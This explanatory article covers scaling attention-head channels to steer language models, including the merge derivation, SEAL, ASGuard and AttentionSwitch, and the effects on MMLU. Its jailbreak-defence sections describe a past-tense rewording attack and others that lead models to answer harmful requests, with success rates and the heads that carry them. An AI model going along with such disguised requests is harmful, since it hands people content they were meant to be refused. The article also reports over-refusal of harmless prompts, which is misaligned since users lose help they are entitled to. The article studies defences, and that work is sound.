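# Scaling individual activation channels to change a language model's behaviour, and the cost to general capability

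## What it means to scale a channel

Activation scaling changes how a trained language model behaves without retraining it. To predict the next word of a text, a language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Activation scaling multiplies some of them by learned factors and leaves the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) unchanged. About a thousand factors can be enough to change the behaviour of a model with eight billion weights. However, other behaviours may depend on the same activations, in which case scaling them can reduce the model's general capability.

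Most of the work on language models is recent. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses learned activation scalars, each of which multiplies a whole activation vector, to flip a model's choice between two answers and to find which parts of the model drive that choice. *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) scales the outputs of attention heads to make models better at finding facts in long texts. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) scales the individual channels of a few heads to defend against jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests so that a model answers them instead of refusing. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also defends against jailbreaks, but uses a single factor per head, which varies with the input.

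### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that SEAL, ASGuard and AttentionSwitch all edit, this vector has 4,096 entries. The model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this case. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that at the top of the stack the vector is the sum of the original token and everything the layers contributed. This running sum is the residual stream. Stoehr and colleagues write out the steps for two older model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and in outline they are

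x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(norm(x))

where x is the residual stream at one position and "norm" brings the vector to a standard size before each computation.

The attention step is the only one that carries information from one position in the text to another. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it consists of 32 parallel heads. For each token, a head has a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 128 numbers. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. Its output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers. The layer then joins its heads' outputs into one vector of 4,096 numbers (32 × 128), multiplies it by an output matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream.

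The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a first matrix, W₁, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix, W₂. The numbers between the two matrices are the feed-forward neurons.

A channel is one coordinate of any of these vectors: a single neuron, one of the 4,096 entries of the residual stream, or one of the 128 outputs of a head. SEAL and ASGuard work on the outputs of heads. Researchers label a head by its layer and number within that layer, so L13H25 is head 25 of layer 13.

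### The operation

Write H for the output of one head over a whole text, a table with one row per token and one column per channel. The edit is

H′ = H ⊙ s

where s is the scaling vector, a list of multipliers with one entry per channel, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The same s applies to every row. A head with 128 channels therefore needs 128 learned numbers, however long the text.

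Take a toy head with three channels whose output at some token is (2, −1, 4), and vary the third multiplier only.

| Scaling vector s | Result H ⊙ s | Effect on the third channel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 4) | none |
| (1, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | ablation: the channel contributes nothing |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 2) | half the strength |
| (1, 1, 1.5) | (2, −1, 6) | half as strong again |
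| (1, 1, −1) | (2, −1, −4) | same strength, opposite sign |

Ablation, a long-used method for finding out what a component does, is a special case of scaling. Setting all of a head's multipliers to zero removes the head. Using different multipliers for different channels also changes the vector's direction, whereas a single factor for the whole head leaves the direction unchanged unless the factor is negative, which reverses it. A channel whose value is zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

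Notation differs a little between papers. Stoehr and colleagues write the multiplier as 1 + βα, where α is learned and β sets the strength of the edit, so α = 0 means no change. Changing β from 1 to −1 reverses the edit.

### Merging the vector into the weights

A channel affects the rest of the model only through the output matrix, W_O. Each channel of a head has its own row in W_O, and the head's contribution to the residual stream is the sum of those rows, each weighted by its channel's activation. Suppose the toy head's three rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Without any edit, the head contributes 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) + 4·(1, 1) = (6, 3). With s = (1, 1, 1.5), the third activation rises from 4 to 6 and the contribution becomes (8, 5). Leaving the activation at 4 and changing the third row to (1.5, 1.5) also gives (8, 5).

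This holds in general. For a single token with activations hᵢ, entry j of the contribution is

Σᵢ (hᵢ sᵢ) Wᵢⱼ = Σᵢ hᵢ (sᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

and in matrix form

(H ⊙ s)W = H(diag(s)W)

where diag(s) is a square matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W by it from the left scales row i by sᵢ. The new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so once an editor has trained s and carried out this multiplication, the model runs exactly as fast as before. Park and colleagues give this derivation for ASGuard. Someone who merges a vector should keep the original weights, however. Dividing by s undoes the merge up to rounding, but a row that s has set to zero is gone.

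The multipliers can also go into the matrix that produces the value vectors. A head averages these vectors across positions without mixing channels, so scaling channel 94 of every value vector gives the same result as scaling channel 94 of the head's output. If the model adds a bias to its values, the bias needs scaling too. Lee and colleagues merge their scales this way in models where each head has its own values.

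Many newer models do not meet that condition because they use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several heads share keys and values while keeping separate queries. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of values, one for every four heads. L13H25, one of the heads in ASGuard's edit, shares its values with heads 24, 26 and 27 of the same layer. A multiplier in the value matrix would also scale those three, which are not on ASGuard's list. Each head still has its own 128 rows in W_O, so for such models the multiplier has to be merged there, as Lee and colleagues also prescribe.

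Merging requires a fixed s, so AttentionSwitch can't be merged, because it recomputes its factor from the head's query at each position of the prompt. Obidov and colleagues measured 202.07 milliseconds per sample with AttentionSwitch, against 196.93 for the unedited models. The increase is under 3%, partly because the scaling stops once the model begins to write its answer. They measured 202.46 milliseconds for ASGuard, so they presumably ran its vectors unmerged.

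### Steering vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning

The best-known alternative for editing activations is the steering vector, which is added to the activations (H + v) instead of multiplying them (H ⊙ s). An added vector changes the activations by the same amount on every text, and it can activate a channel that was inactive. The effect of scaling grows with the activation and is zero where the activation is zero, so scaling can directly only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a head already computes. This restriction has some appeal for repairing a model, because the edit to a channel does nothing on texts where that channel is inactive.

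Scaling is known for needing fewer learned numbers than adding steering vectors, but the saving depends on how each edit is applied. Stoehr and colleagues compare the two on GPT2-XL, a model with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 entries, for a prompt of 19 tokens. Steering vectors at every layer and position need 19 × 48 × 1,600 = 1,459,200 learned numbers, while activation scalars need only 19 × 48 = 912. The entire difference comes from using one factor per vector. One multiplier per channel at the same points would also need 1,459,200 numbers, while a single steering vector, added at one layer to every token, needs 1,600.

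*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the most widely used parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it, giving W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r, the rank, limits how many independent directions the addition can act in. With r = 4, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 learned numbers instead of 16.8 million. Like scaling, LoRA can be merged into the weights, because BA has the same shape as W₀, so it adds no computation when the model runs. Unlike scaling, it can route any input coordinate to any output coordinate and so build combinations that the model did not have. Scaling cannot do this because diag(s) is zero off its diagonal.

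Lee and colleagues describe LoRA's space of possible edits as wider than SEAL's and containing it, which is true if the rank is high enough. Scaling one head of 128 channels changes W_O by (diag(s) − I)W, where I is the identity matrix, and this change can have rank 128. LoRA at rank 4, the setting they compared with, cannot exactly reproduce a change of that rank. So a scaling vector has very few learned numbers, but the change it makes to the weights need not be low-rank.

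Full fine-tuning updates all the weights without restriction, including the feed-forward matrices. As Hu and colleagues point out, the change it learns has as many parameters as the model itself. The counts for Llama-3.1-8B compare as follows.

| Edit | Where it acts | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL, one scalar per head | all 1,024 heads | 1,024 |
| ASGuard, one multiplier per channel | 11 heads | 1,408 |
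| One steering vector | residual stream after one layer | 4,096 |
| AttentionSwitch, input-dependent factor | a fifth of the heads | about 26,000 |
| SEAL, one multiplier per channel | all 1,024 heads | 131,072 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | four attention matrices in each layer | 3,407,872 |
| Full fine-tuning | everything | about 8 billion |

ASGuard's count is 11 heads × 128 channels, for an edit against one particular disguise. For two other attacks on the same model, Park and colleagues list four heads and two heads, which would make 512 and 256 numbers. The count covers only ASGuard's scaling stage. The full method then trains the model's weights while a scaling vector is active and removes the vector afterwards, so it produces a fine-tuned model. AttentionSwitch learns K(d + 1) numbers for K heads of d channels, because each head needs d weights to turn its query into a factor, plus a constant.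 In the LoRA row, the query and output matrices take 32,768 numbers each in every layer. The key and value matrices are smaller because heads share them, and they take 20,480 each.

### Where the idea comes from

Learned multipliers on activations are older than the transformer. Speech recognition researchers used them to adapt a network trained on many voices to a single speaker, because a few minutes of one person's speech are too little to retrain the network. In *Learning Hidden Unit Contributions for Unsupervised Acoustic Model Adaptation*, Swietojanski, Li and Renals (2016) gave every hidden unit an amplitude for each speaker, usually between 0 and 2, and kept all other weights fixed. Their standard network had six hidden layers of 2,048 units, so each speaker needed 12,288 amplitudes. They trained these using the network's own first transcript as the target. Across four benchmarks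 and 270 test speakers, word error rates fell by 5% to 23% in relative terms. Swietojanski et al. credit the idea of learning amplitudes to Trentin, and its first use for speaker adaptation to Abdel-Hamid and Jiang.

Learning hidden unit contributions was attractive because it trains so few numbers that there is little room for overfitting. *Lattice-Based Unsupervised Test-Time Adaptation of Neural Network Acoustic Models* (2019) explains that multiplying a layer's activations by a full matrix can adapt the layer to a speaker but tends to overfit, while learning hidden unit contributions adapts only the matrix's diagonal. That diagonal is diag(s) in the derivation above.

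In computer vision, Jie Hu, Li Shen and colleagues (2017) also used channel multipliers. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* describes a small block that averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through two further layers, and produces a factor between 0 and 1 for every channel. Networks with these blocks won that year's ImageNet classification contest. The block computes new factors for each image and is part of the network from the start of training, rather than an edit to a finished model. AttentionSwitch keeps the input-dependent factor but computes it from a head's query.

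The direct ancestor of SEAL and ASGuard is (IA)³, short for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, wanted to teach a model a new task from a few dozen examples, and to let one copy of the model handle requests for many tasks in the same batch. They put three learned vectors into every layer:

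softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ Kᵀ)/√d_k)(l_v ⊙ V)  and  (l_ff ⊙ γ(W₁x))W₂

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of a key, softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and γ is the nonlinear function. The vector l_v scales the values, which is equivalent to scaling a head's output, as shown above. The vector l_ff scales the feed-forward neurons. The vector l_k changes how well keys match queries, and so which positions the head attends to, which output scaling cannot do. All three vectors start as lists of ones, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

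On T0-3B, a model with three billion weights, (IA)³ was the only parameter-efficient method in the comparison to reach higher accuracy than full fine-tuning. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, says that (IA)³ trains about 0.02% as many parameters as the model has weights, and that LoRA trains 16 times as many as (IA)³. The guide also says that l_ff, unlike the other two vectors, adds computation at inference. Liu and colleagues say that all three can be merged into the weights, and the identity above supports them. The nonlinear function between W₁ and l_ff generally prevents a merge into W₁, but l_ff can be merged into W₂ because nothing separates them. *SynMOE* (2026), a paper on models for program code, still presents (IA)³ as the multiplicative counterpart to LoRA.

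(IA)³ differs from its descendants in purpose, which makes its side effects less important. A vector that teaches a model one task can be active only for that task's requests, so its effect on the model's knowledge of an unrelated subject such as chemistry hardly matters. A scaling vector permanently merged into a chat model, however, affects every request.

### The basic measures

Researchers measure the target behaviour to see whether a scaling edit has worked, and test other abilities to see whether it has harmed them. For jailbreaks, they usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests disguised by a given technique that the model answers. Park and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, reworded each of them 20 times, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 1 to 10, with 10 for full compliance. Obidov and colleagues report the complement, an attack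 rejection rate, so a higher score is better in their paper but worse in Park's.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that look harmful, for example because they contain an alarming word. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless, which shows up in its over-refusal rate.

General capability here means performance on tasks unrelated to the target behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

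None of these numbers can be compared across studies. Before any edit, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 42% in the tests by Park and colleagues and about 12.5% in those by Obidov and colleagues, who used different attacks and a different judge. Its over-refusal rate was 28.9% on one set of prompts and 7.6% on the other. Its MMLU score was 68.2 in the first study and 53.1 in the second, a larger difference than most edits produce. An edit's effect is therefore best judged by comparing the edited and unedited models on the same test.

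## Choosing which heads and channels to scale

Most scaling edits act on only some of a model's heads and channels. One way to choose them is to remove heads one at a time and directly measure how the target behaviour changes. Tracing which connections inside the model carry the behaviour estimates the same effect from gradients, with much less compute. A third option is to train the choice together with the multipliers. This shows that the selected heads are enough for the edit to work, but it is weaker evidence about what those heads did before the edit.

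### Removing one head at a time

Lee and colleagues began with LongChat-7B, an open model that accepts texts of up to 32,000 tokens but uses longer texts less well. They tested it on line retrieval, in which the model reads many labelled lines, each containing a number of up to five digits, and has to return the number from one named line. The unedited model got 98% right at 9,000 tokens and 32% at 31,000. They then removed one head at a time and repeated the test at a medium and a long text length.

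Removing a single head raised or lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more. Losses are expected if a head helps with retrieval, but the gains mean that some heads interfere with it and that weakening them might help. The effects were consistent across the two lengths, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Luck is a concern because all the scores Lee and colleagues report for this task are multiples of two points, which suggests 50 questions per length. A 20-point change would then be ten questions, and a few of the 1,024 heads would stand out by chance at any one length.

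The effect of removing a head may not predict the effect of slightly weakening it, because later layers respond nonlinearly. The effects of single heads also may not add up, because one head may compensate for the loss of another. Lee and colleagues therefore tested groups of heads. When they multiplied the outputs of all heads whose removal had helped at both lengths by 0.9, accuracy at 31,000 tokens rose from 32% to 56%. Applying the same factor to the heads whose removal had hurt caused a large drop. Scaling the harmful heads by 0.9 and the helpful ones by 1.1 together raised accuracy above 56%. In this case, the single-head results were a good guide to the effect of slightly scaling many heads at once.

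Channels within the same head can have opposite effects on accuracy. Removing L1H18 had helped most, so the researchers tested removing each of its 128 channels separately. Removing channel 94 alone raised accuracy by 12 points, which was most of the gain from removing the whole head, while removing some of the other channels lowered accuracy. They found a similar mixture in L13H16, the head whose removal had hurt most. Shrinking all of L1H18 therefore also shrinks channels that were helping.

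The drawback is the number of runs. With 50 questions, one pass over the heads takes 51,200 prompts per text length, and a pass over all the channels would take 6.6 million. Lee and colleagues considered this infeasible for every new task, so SEAL trains multipliers for all heads at once, without selecting any beforehand, and uses the gradients to find the ones that matter. They recommend that anyone who wants to understand the result first train one factor per head, to see which heads matter, and then look at the channels.

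### Comparing circuits

ASGuard addresses a narrower problem. Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it in the past tense. To find the heads responsible for this lapse, rather than all the heads involved in handling harmful requests, Park and colleagues sorted pairs of present-tense and past-tense requests into two classes. In a "False-to-True" pair, the model refuses the present-tense version and answers the past-tense one, while in an "Always-False" pair it refuses both.

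For each class they built a circuit, which is a small part of the model that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads, the feed-forward steps, the input and the output. An edge runs from a component u to a later component v, because v reads the residual stream to which u has added its output. Llama-3.1-8B has more than half a million such edges. Testing each one separately would take a run per edge, so they estimated the effects with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

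score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂(input of v),  k = 1, …, m

The formula compares two runs of the model:

- z stands for the activations in the "clean" run, on the past-tense prompt, and z′ for those in the "corrupted" run, on the present-tense prompt. In a False-to-True pair, the clean run includes the harmful answer that the model gave and the corrupted run includes a refusal. In an Always-False pair, both include a refusal.
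- z_u − z′_u is the change in u's output between the two runs.
- L measures how far the model's predictions have moved, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- The derivative is the rate at which L changes when v's input changes.
- The sum, divided by m, averages that derivative over m points on the straight line from z′ to z. Park and colleagues used 100 points.

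The product estimates how much L would change if v received u's output from the other run while everything else stayed the same. The gradient is averaged because its value at a single point can misestimate the effect. Suppose L rises one for one with v's input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat, and u moves that input from 0 to 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so a score based only on that point would be zero. The average gradient along the path is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the true effect, 1. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all edges, so a prompt pair needs about 100 forward and backward passes instead of half a million runs.

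Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, about 1% of the total. They ablated everything outside the resulting circuit and confirmed that the behaviour survived. They repeated the construction with five wordings of the refusal, pruned the weaker edges, and kept only the components of the False-to-True circuits that were missing from the Always-False circuits. Every feed-forward step appeared in both, so only heads remained: 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10 in OLMo-2-7B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 7 in Qwen2.5-7B.

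The subtraction makes the selected heads specific to one attack. For Llama, the researchers also listed heads for an attack that appends an optimised string of characters and for one that rewrites requests as formal logic. Only L0H3 is on more than one of the three lists. They also ran Sahara, an earlier method for finding heads that matter for safety in general. The heads it selected often overlapped with those common to both classes of circuit, and less often with the tense-specific ones. Scaling the common heads could therefore disturb refusal as a whole, which is a good reason to leave them unchanged when fixing a single vulnerability.

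Circuit scores are estimates, so Park and colleagues checked them by ablating the listed heads and measuring the attack success rate again.

| Model | Heads ablated | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 51% | 41% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 28% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 38% | 34% |

The drops range from 4 to 13 points, whereas ablating the same number of random heads lowered the rate by only 1 or 2 points. The test set has 100 requests, so the evidence is good for Llama and Qwen but weak for Gemma, where the difference from random heads is two or three requests. Even on Llama, more than two thirds of the attacks that had succeeded before ablation still worked. The rest of the effect may come from the feed-forward steps and the common heads, which the subtraction deliberately discards. Park and colleagues concluded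 that ablation is too blunt and that the heads need rescaling instead.

To study what the 11 Llama heads compute, they also trained a linear classifier on each head's output to tell past from present tense. It was right 76.6% of the time for L13H25 and 73.4% for L10H25, compared with 50% for guessing. For some of the other heads, it did no better than guessing. Yet editing only the most tense-sensitive heads worked less well than editing all 11, so a head can matter for the attack even if the classifier can't detect tense from its output.

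### Scaling random heads as a control

The ablation check compares chosen heads with random ones by setting each group to zero. For a scaling edit, it is more relevant to compare them after training. Park and colleagues drew ten Llama heads from outside the tense circuits and trained channel multipliers on them with the same settings.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
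| Unedited | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| Ten random heads scaled | 25% | 43.3% | 67.4 |
| Eleven chosen heads scaled | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3 |

Zeroing random heads did almost nothing, but training multipliers on them removed 17 of the 42 points. With 128 free multipliers per head, training can apparently make heads promote refusal even if they had no part in the original failure. A successful scaling edit is therefore poor evidence that the scaled heads caused the problem. The choice of heads still matters, since scaling the circuit heads reduced attack success by a further 12 points. Scaling "temporal heads", which an earlier study had linked to recalling facts about particular times, barely changed attack success.

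More surprisingly, scaling the chosen heads lowered MMLU by 3.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the random heads, and raised over-refusal by 37 points, compared with 14. Part of the difference is because scaling the chosen heads was a stronger edit, but it also lowered MMLU more for each point of attack success removed (about 0.13 points, compared with 0.05). The comparison uses one random draw on one model, and the two edits differ in strength, so the ratio is weak evidence. A fair test would compare several random draws with the chosen heads at equal attack success.

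Still, the result is enough to reject the idea that an edit is safe for general capability because it acts on causally relevant heads. The ablation check points the same way. Setting the 11 heads to zero, with no training at all, lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.2 to 65.2, so these heads were doing work that the knowledge test depends on. (In the other three models, ablation cost less than one point.)

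This can happen because the selection procedure uses only harmful requests in both classes of pairs, so the edge scores don't measure what a head does on a chemistry question or ordinary prose. A head that contributes only to the jailbreak gets the same score as one that also contributes to many other tasks. Subtracting the Always-False circuits removes heads that are common to all harmful requests, but not heads that are important for harmless ones.

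If the choice of heads is meant to protect capability, the editor has to measure capability during selection, for example by ablating each candidate on harmless text and excluding those whose ablation does the most damage. With about ten candidates, this takes little compute. Obidov and colleagues describe a related approach, CAST, which identifies heads where safety training conflicts with language modelling and fine-tunes only the heads with less conflict.

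### Learning the choice together with the scale

Obidov and colleagues object to choosing heads first and fitting the edit afterwards, because the best place for an edit may depend on the edit. A head that makes no difference when removed might be useful when amplified, and ablation would never reveal it. AttentionSwitch therefore trains both together. Each head j has a trainable selection score sⱼ, and the editor sets a budget of K heads. At every training step,

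zⱼ = sⱼ + γⱼ

mⱼ = 1 if zⱼ is among the K largest, otherwise 0

new output of head j = [1 + mⱼ(αⱼ − 1)] oⱼ

where oⱼ is the head's original output and αⱼ its scaling factor. With m = 0 the output stays as it was, and with m = 1 it becomes αo. The term γⱼ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which gives heads with lower scores an occasional turn.

A top-K choice gives no useful gradient for training, because a small change in sⱼ has no effect unless it moves the head past the cut-off, where m jumps from 0 to 1. AttentionSwitch uses the exact choice to compute the model's output, but computes the gradient from the smooth function K · softmax(z/τ), whose entries also sum to K. A smaller τ concentrates this function on the heads with the highest scores.

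The training has three stages: 8 passes over the data with all heads active, 12 in which selection and scaling train together, and 8 to refine the factors of the final K heads. The first stage seems useful because it moves the factors away from 1. The derivative of a head's output with respect to m is (α − 1)o, which is zero while α is 1, so selection gets no training signal from a head until its factor has changed.

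Unlike the circuit scores, this selection partly accounts for side effects, because the training examples include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. However, the smaller of the two main settings has only 15 harmless prompts.

To measure how much the choice of heads contributes, Obidov and colleagues varied the heads and kept the scaling method the same. The figures are averages over five models after training on 30 examples. Those for harmful prompts are also averaged over nine types of attack.

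| Heads scaled | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% |
| All | 92.26% | 97.36% |
| 20%, chosen by ASGuard's selector | 94.73% | 97.52% |
| 20%, chosen jointly with the scale | 96.58% | 97.68% |

Scaling every head, without any selection, achieves 21 of the 25 points of improvement. Selection makes more difference to the share of attacks that still succeed, which falls from 7.7% with all heads to 5.3% with ASGuard's selector and 3.4% with joint training. The comparison uses the top fifth of heads in ASGuard's ranking, which is over 200 heads in Llama, so it does not test the short lists that Park and colleagues used.

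A second experiment compares joint training, which chooses the heads while training the factors, with choosing the heads first. For factors that vary with the input, choosing first lowered the rejection rate from 96.58% to 92.65% and raised over-refusal from 10.1% to 14.4%. For fixed factors, which an editor can merge into the weights, joint training rejected 82.87% of attacks and choosing first rejected 80.78%, with almost equal over-refusal.

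Obidov and colleagues also varied the budget.

| Share of heads scaled | Attacks rejected, 30 training examples | Attacks rejected, 120 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6% | 85.8% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

The best results are at budgets of 20% to 30%, but the curve is flat around the peak. With 30 examples, the standard error across models is about 2 points at a budget of 20%, so the data are too noisy to distinguish 20% from 30% or even 50%. The drop towards 100% may be due to overfitting, since it is smaller with more training data.

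At the low end, 1% of Llama's heads is ten heads, about as many as ASGuard uses. That is too few for AttentionSwitch, which has one factor per head and has to stop nine types of attack, whereas ASGuard has 128 multipliers per head and only one attack to stop. The share of harmless prompts answered stayed between about 97% and 99% at every budget. The experiment did not include MMLU, so it does not show whether a smaller budget also does less harm to knowledge.

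Obidov and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds and compared the heads selected. Two runs on the same model shared 71% to 79% of their heads, where chance would give 20%. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.583, against 0.111 by chance. The selection is clearly far from arbitrary. But about a quarter of the heads changed from run to run while the defence worked equally well, so a head's presence in the final set doesn't prove that the edit needs it.

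Learning which heads and channels to scale is quick. Training took 63 seconds per model on average with 30 examples and just under five minutes with 120, and it requires no separate search for heads beforehand.

### Behaviours spread over many heads

All these selection methods assume that a limited number of heads carry the behaviour. Park and colleagues name this as a limitation of ASGuard, which depends on "localizable causal circuits". Probes, which are small models trained to predict something from a head's activations, can test the assumption with little compute. If probes on a few heads predict much better than probes on the rest, the information is concentrated in those heads.

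Probes can also be used to choose heads. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a steering method, trains a linear probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers and adds steering vectors to the heads with the most accurate probes. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the linear probe with a nonlinear one. On Qwen2.5-7B, its 48 highest-ranked heads had little overlap with ITI's top 48.

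Probes meant to find the same thing can select very different heads, and steering a poor selection can be worse than leaving the model unedited. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, the unedited model scored 40.2%. Steering ITI's heads lowered the score to 24.5%, while steering REAL's heads, each weighted by its probe's performance, raised it to 44.4%.

The number of heads mattered too. On Llama-2-7B, Zhan and colleagues got their best score, 40.7%, by steering 30 heads, up from 28.5% without steering. When they steered all 1,024 heads at equal strength, the score fell to 17.8%. Scaling all heads did not cause this harm in the experiments with SEAL and AttentionSwitch, perhaps because a trained multiplier can stay close to 1 where a change would hurt, while a steering vector of fixed strength changes every head it is applied to. Probing also takes time. REAL needs about 50 seconds per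 head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads in sequence, although the probes can train in parallel.

Some behaviours can't be traced to a small set of heads. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, studied whether a model's activations show when its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong. They trained a separate probe on each of the 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B to predict, for each answer option, the difference between the ideal probability (1 for the right option, 0 for the others) and the probability the model gave.

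No single head was a good predictor. The best explained 8.5% of the variance and the average head 2.2%. It took the 526 highest-scoring heads, 55% of the total, to reach 80% of the summed scores. The top 48, as many as ITI and REAL steer, made up 15.8%. If all heads scored equally, it would take 768 to reach 80%, and any 48 would make up 5%. Some heads therefore carry more of the signal than others, but none stands out.

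Miao and colleagues found the same pattern at a finer level using a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Ablating 300 of these features one at a time changed the model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Strengthening the 128 most promising features together slightly reduced accuracy.

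The count of 526 is a limited guide to editing because heads can carry the same information, so adding up their separate scores does not give a true total. A probe also shows only that a head contains information, not that the model uses it. Conversely, some of the tense-specific heads in Llama mattered for the attack although a probe could read nothing about tense from them. Before giving up on a small edit, an editor should therefore ablate or scale the highest-ranked heads in groups of increasing size and compare each group with random heads.

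If the effect keeps growing as the number of scaled heads reaches the hundreds, a short list of heads will miss most of the behaviour. The editor can then scale all heads, as SEAL does, or edit the residual stream instead. In DeepSeek-7B, the signal was spread thinly across heads, but a single probe on the residual stream could detect it. The probe was most useful in layers 17 to 21 of 30, and combining several layers brought no meaningful improvement.

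## One multiplier per head or one per channel

For each chosen head, an editor can use a single multiplier or one for each of the head's 128 channels. A single multiplier, called a head scalar, changes only the length of the head's output, while a set of per-channel multipliers, called a scaling vector, can also change its direction. Lee and colleagues got better retrieval with one multiplier per channel, but Obidov and colleagues got a better jailbreak defence with one per head. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in how much room they left for improvement and in which side effects they measured.

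### Length and direction

Take the toy head again, with output h = (2, −1, 4). A head scalar of 1.5 gives (3, −1.5, 6), which points the same way and is half as long again. The scaling vector (1, 1, 1.5) gives h′ = (2, −1, 6). The angle θ between the old and new outputs follows from

cos θ = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|) = (4 + 1 + 24) / (√21 × √41) ≈ 0.988

so the output has turned by 8.8°. Halving the third channel instead would turn it by 19°.

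The change in direction matters because it changes what the head adds to the residual stream through the output matrix. With the same output matrix as before, the scaling vector changes the toy head's contribution from (6, 3) to (8, 5), while the head scalar changes it to (9, 4.5), which keeps the 2:1 proportion.

How far a scaling vector turns the output depends on the token. The vector (1, 1, 1.5) turns (4, −1, 2) by 10.2° but does not turn (0, 0, 4) at all. If all the multipliers are positive, the largest, a, and the smallest, b, set a limit:

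cos θ ≥ 2√(ab) / (a + b)

Multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 can rotate an output by at most 5.7°, while multipliers between 1/5 and 5 can rotate it by up to 67°.

Even a fixed scaling vector can affect texts differently, because each multiplier has little effect on texts where its channel's activation is small. A fixed head scalar can't do this because it multiplies the head's whole output by the same factor on every text.

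### Are a head's channels arbitrary?

A scaling vector depends on the coordinates in which the model happens to store a head's output. Let X be the input to the head, A its attention weights, W_V the matrix that produces its values, and W_O its own 128 rows of the output matrix. Ignoring biases, the head contributes

A X W_V W_O

to the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, the two weight matrices act only through their product. Now choose any invertible 128 by 128 matrix R, and replace W_V by W_V R and W_O by R⁻¹W_O. The contribution becomes

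A X (W_V R)(R⁻¹ W_O) = A X W_V W_O

so the model gives the same output on every text. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this symmetry to compare separately trained models. But each channel is now a mixture of the old ones, and a per-channel edit does something else:

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | W_V W_O | W_V W_O |
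| Head scalar c | c W_V W_O | c W_V W_O |
| Scaling vector s | W_V diag(s) W_O | W_V R diag(s) R⁻¹ W_O |

Multiplying a whole head by one scalar c has the same effect in any basis, because R(cI)R⁻¹ = cI for any change of basis R. If each channel has its own multiplier, given by a vector s, the effect depends on the basis. R diag(s) R⁻¹ is generally not diagonal, so applying the same multipliers in a new basis produces a different edit.

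Suppose a head with two channels outputs (3, 1), and the editor sets the second channel to zero, leaving (3, 0). In coordinates rotated by 45°, the original output is (2.83, −1.41). Setting the second number to zero there and rotating back gives (2, 2). No pair of multipliers in the rotated model would remove the original second channel on every input. If the change of coordinates R only reorders or rescales the channels, the editor can still make the same edit, because the matrix of multipliers stays diagonal.

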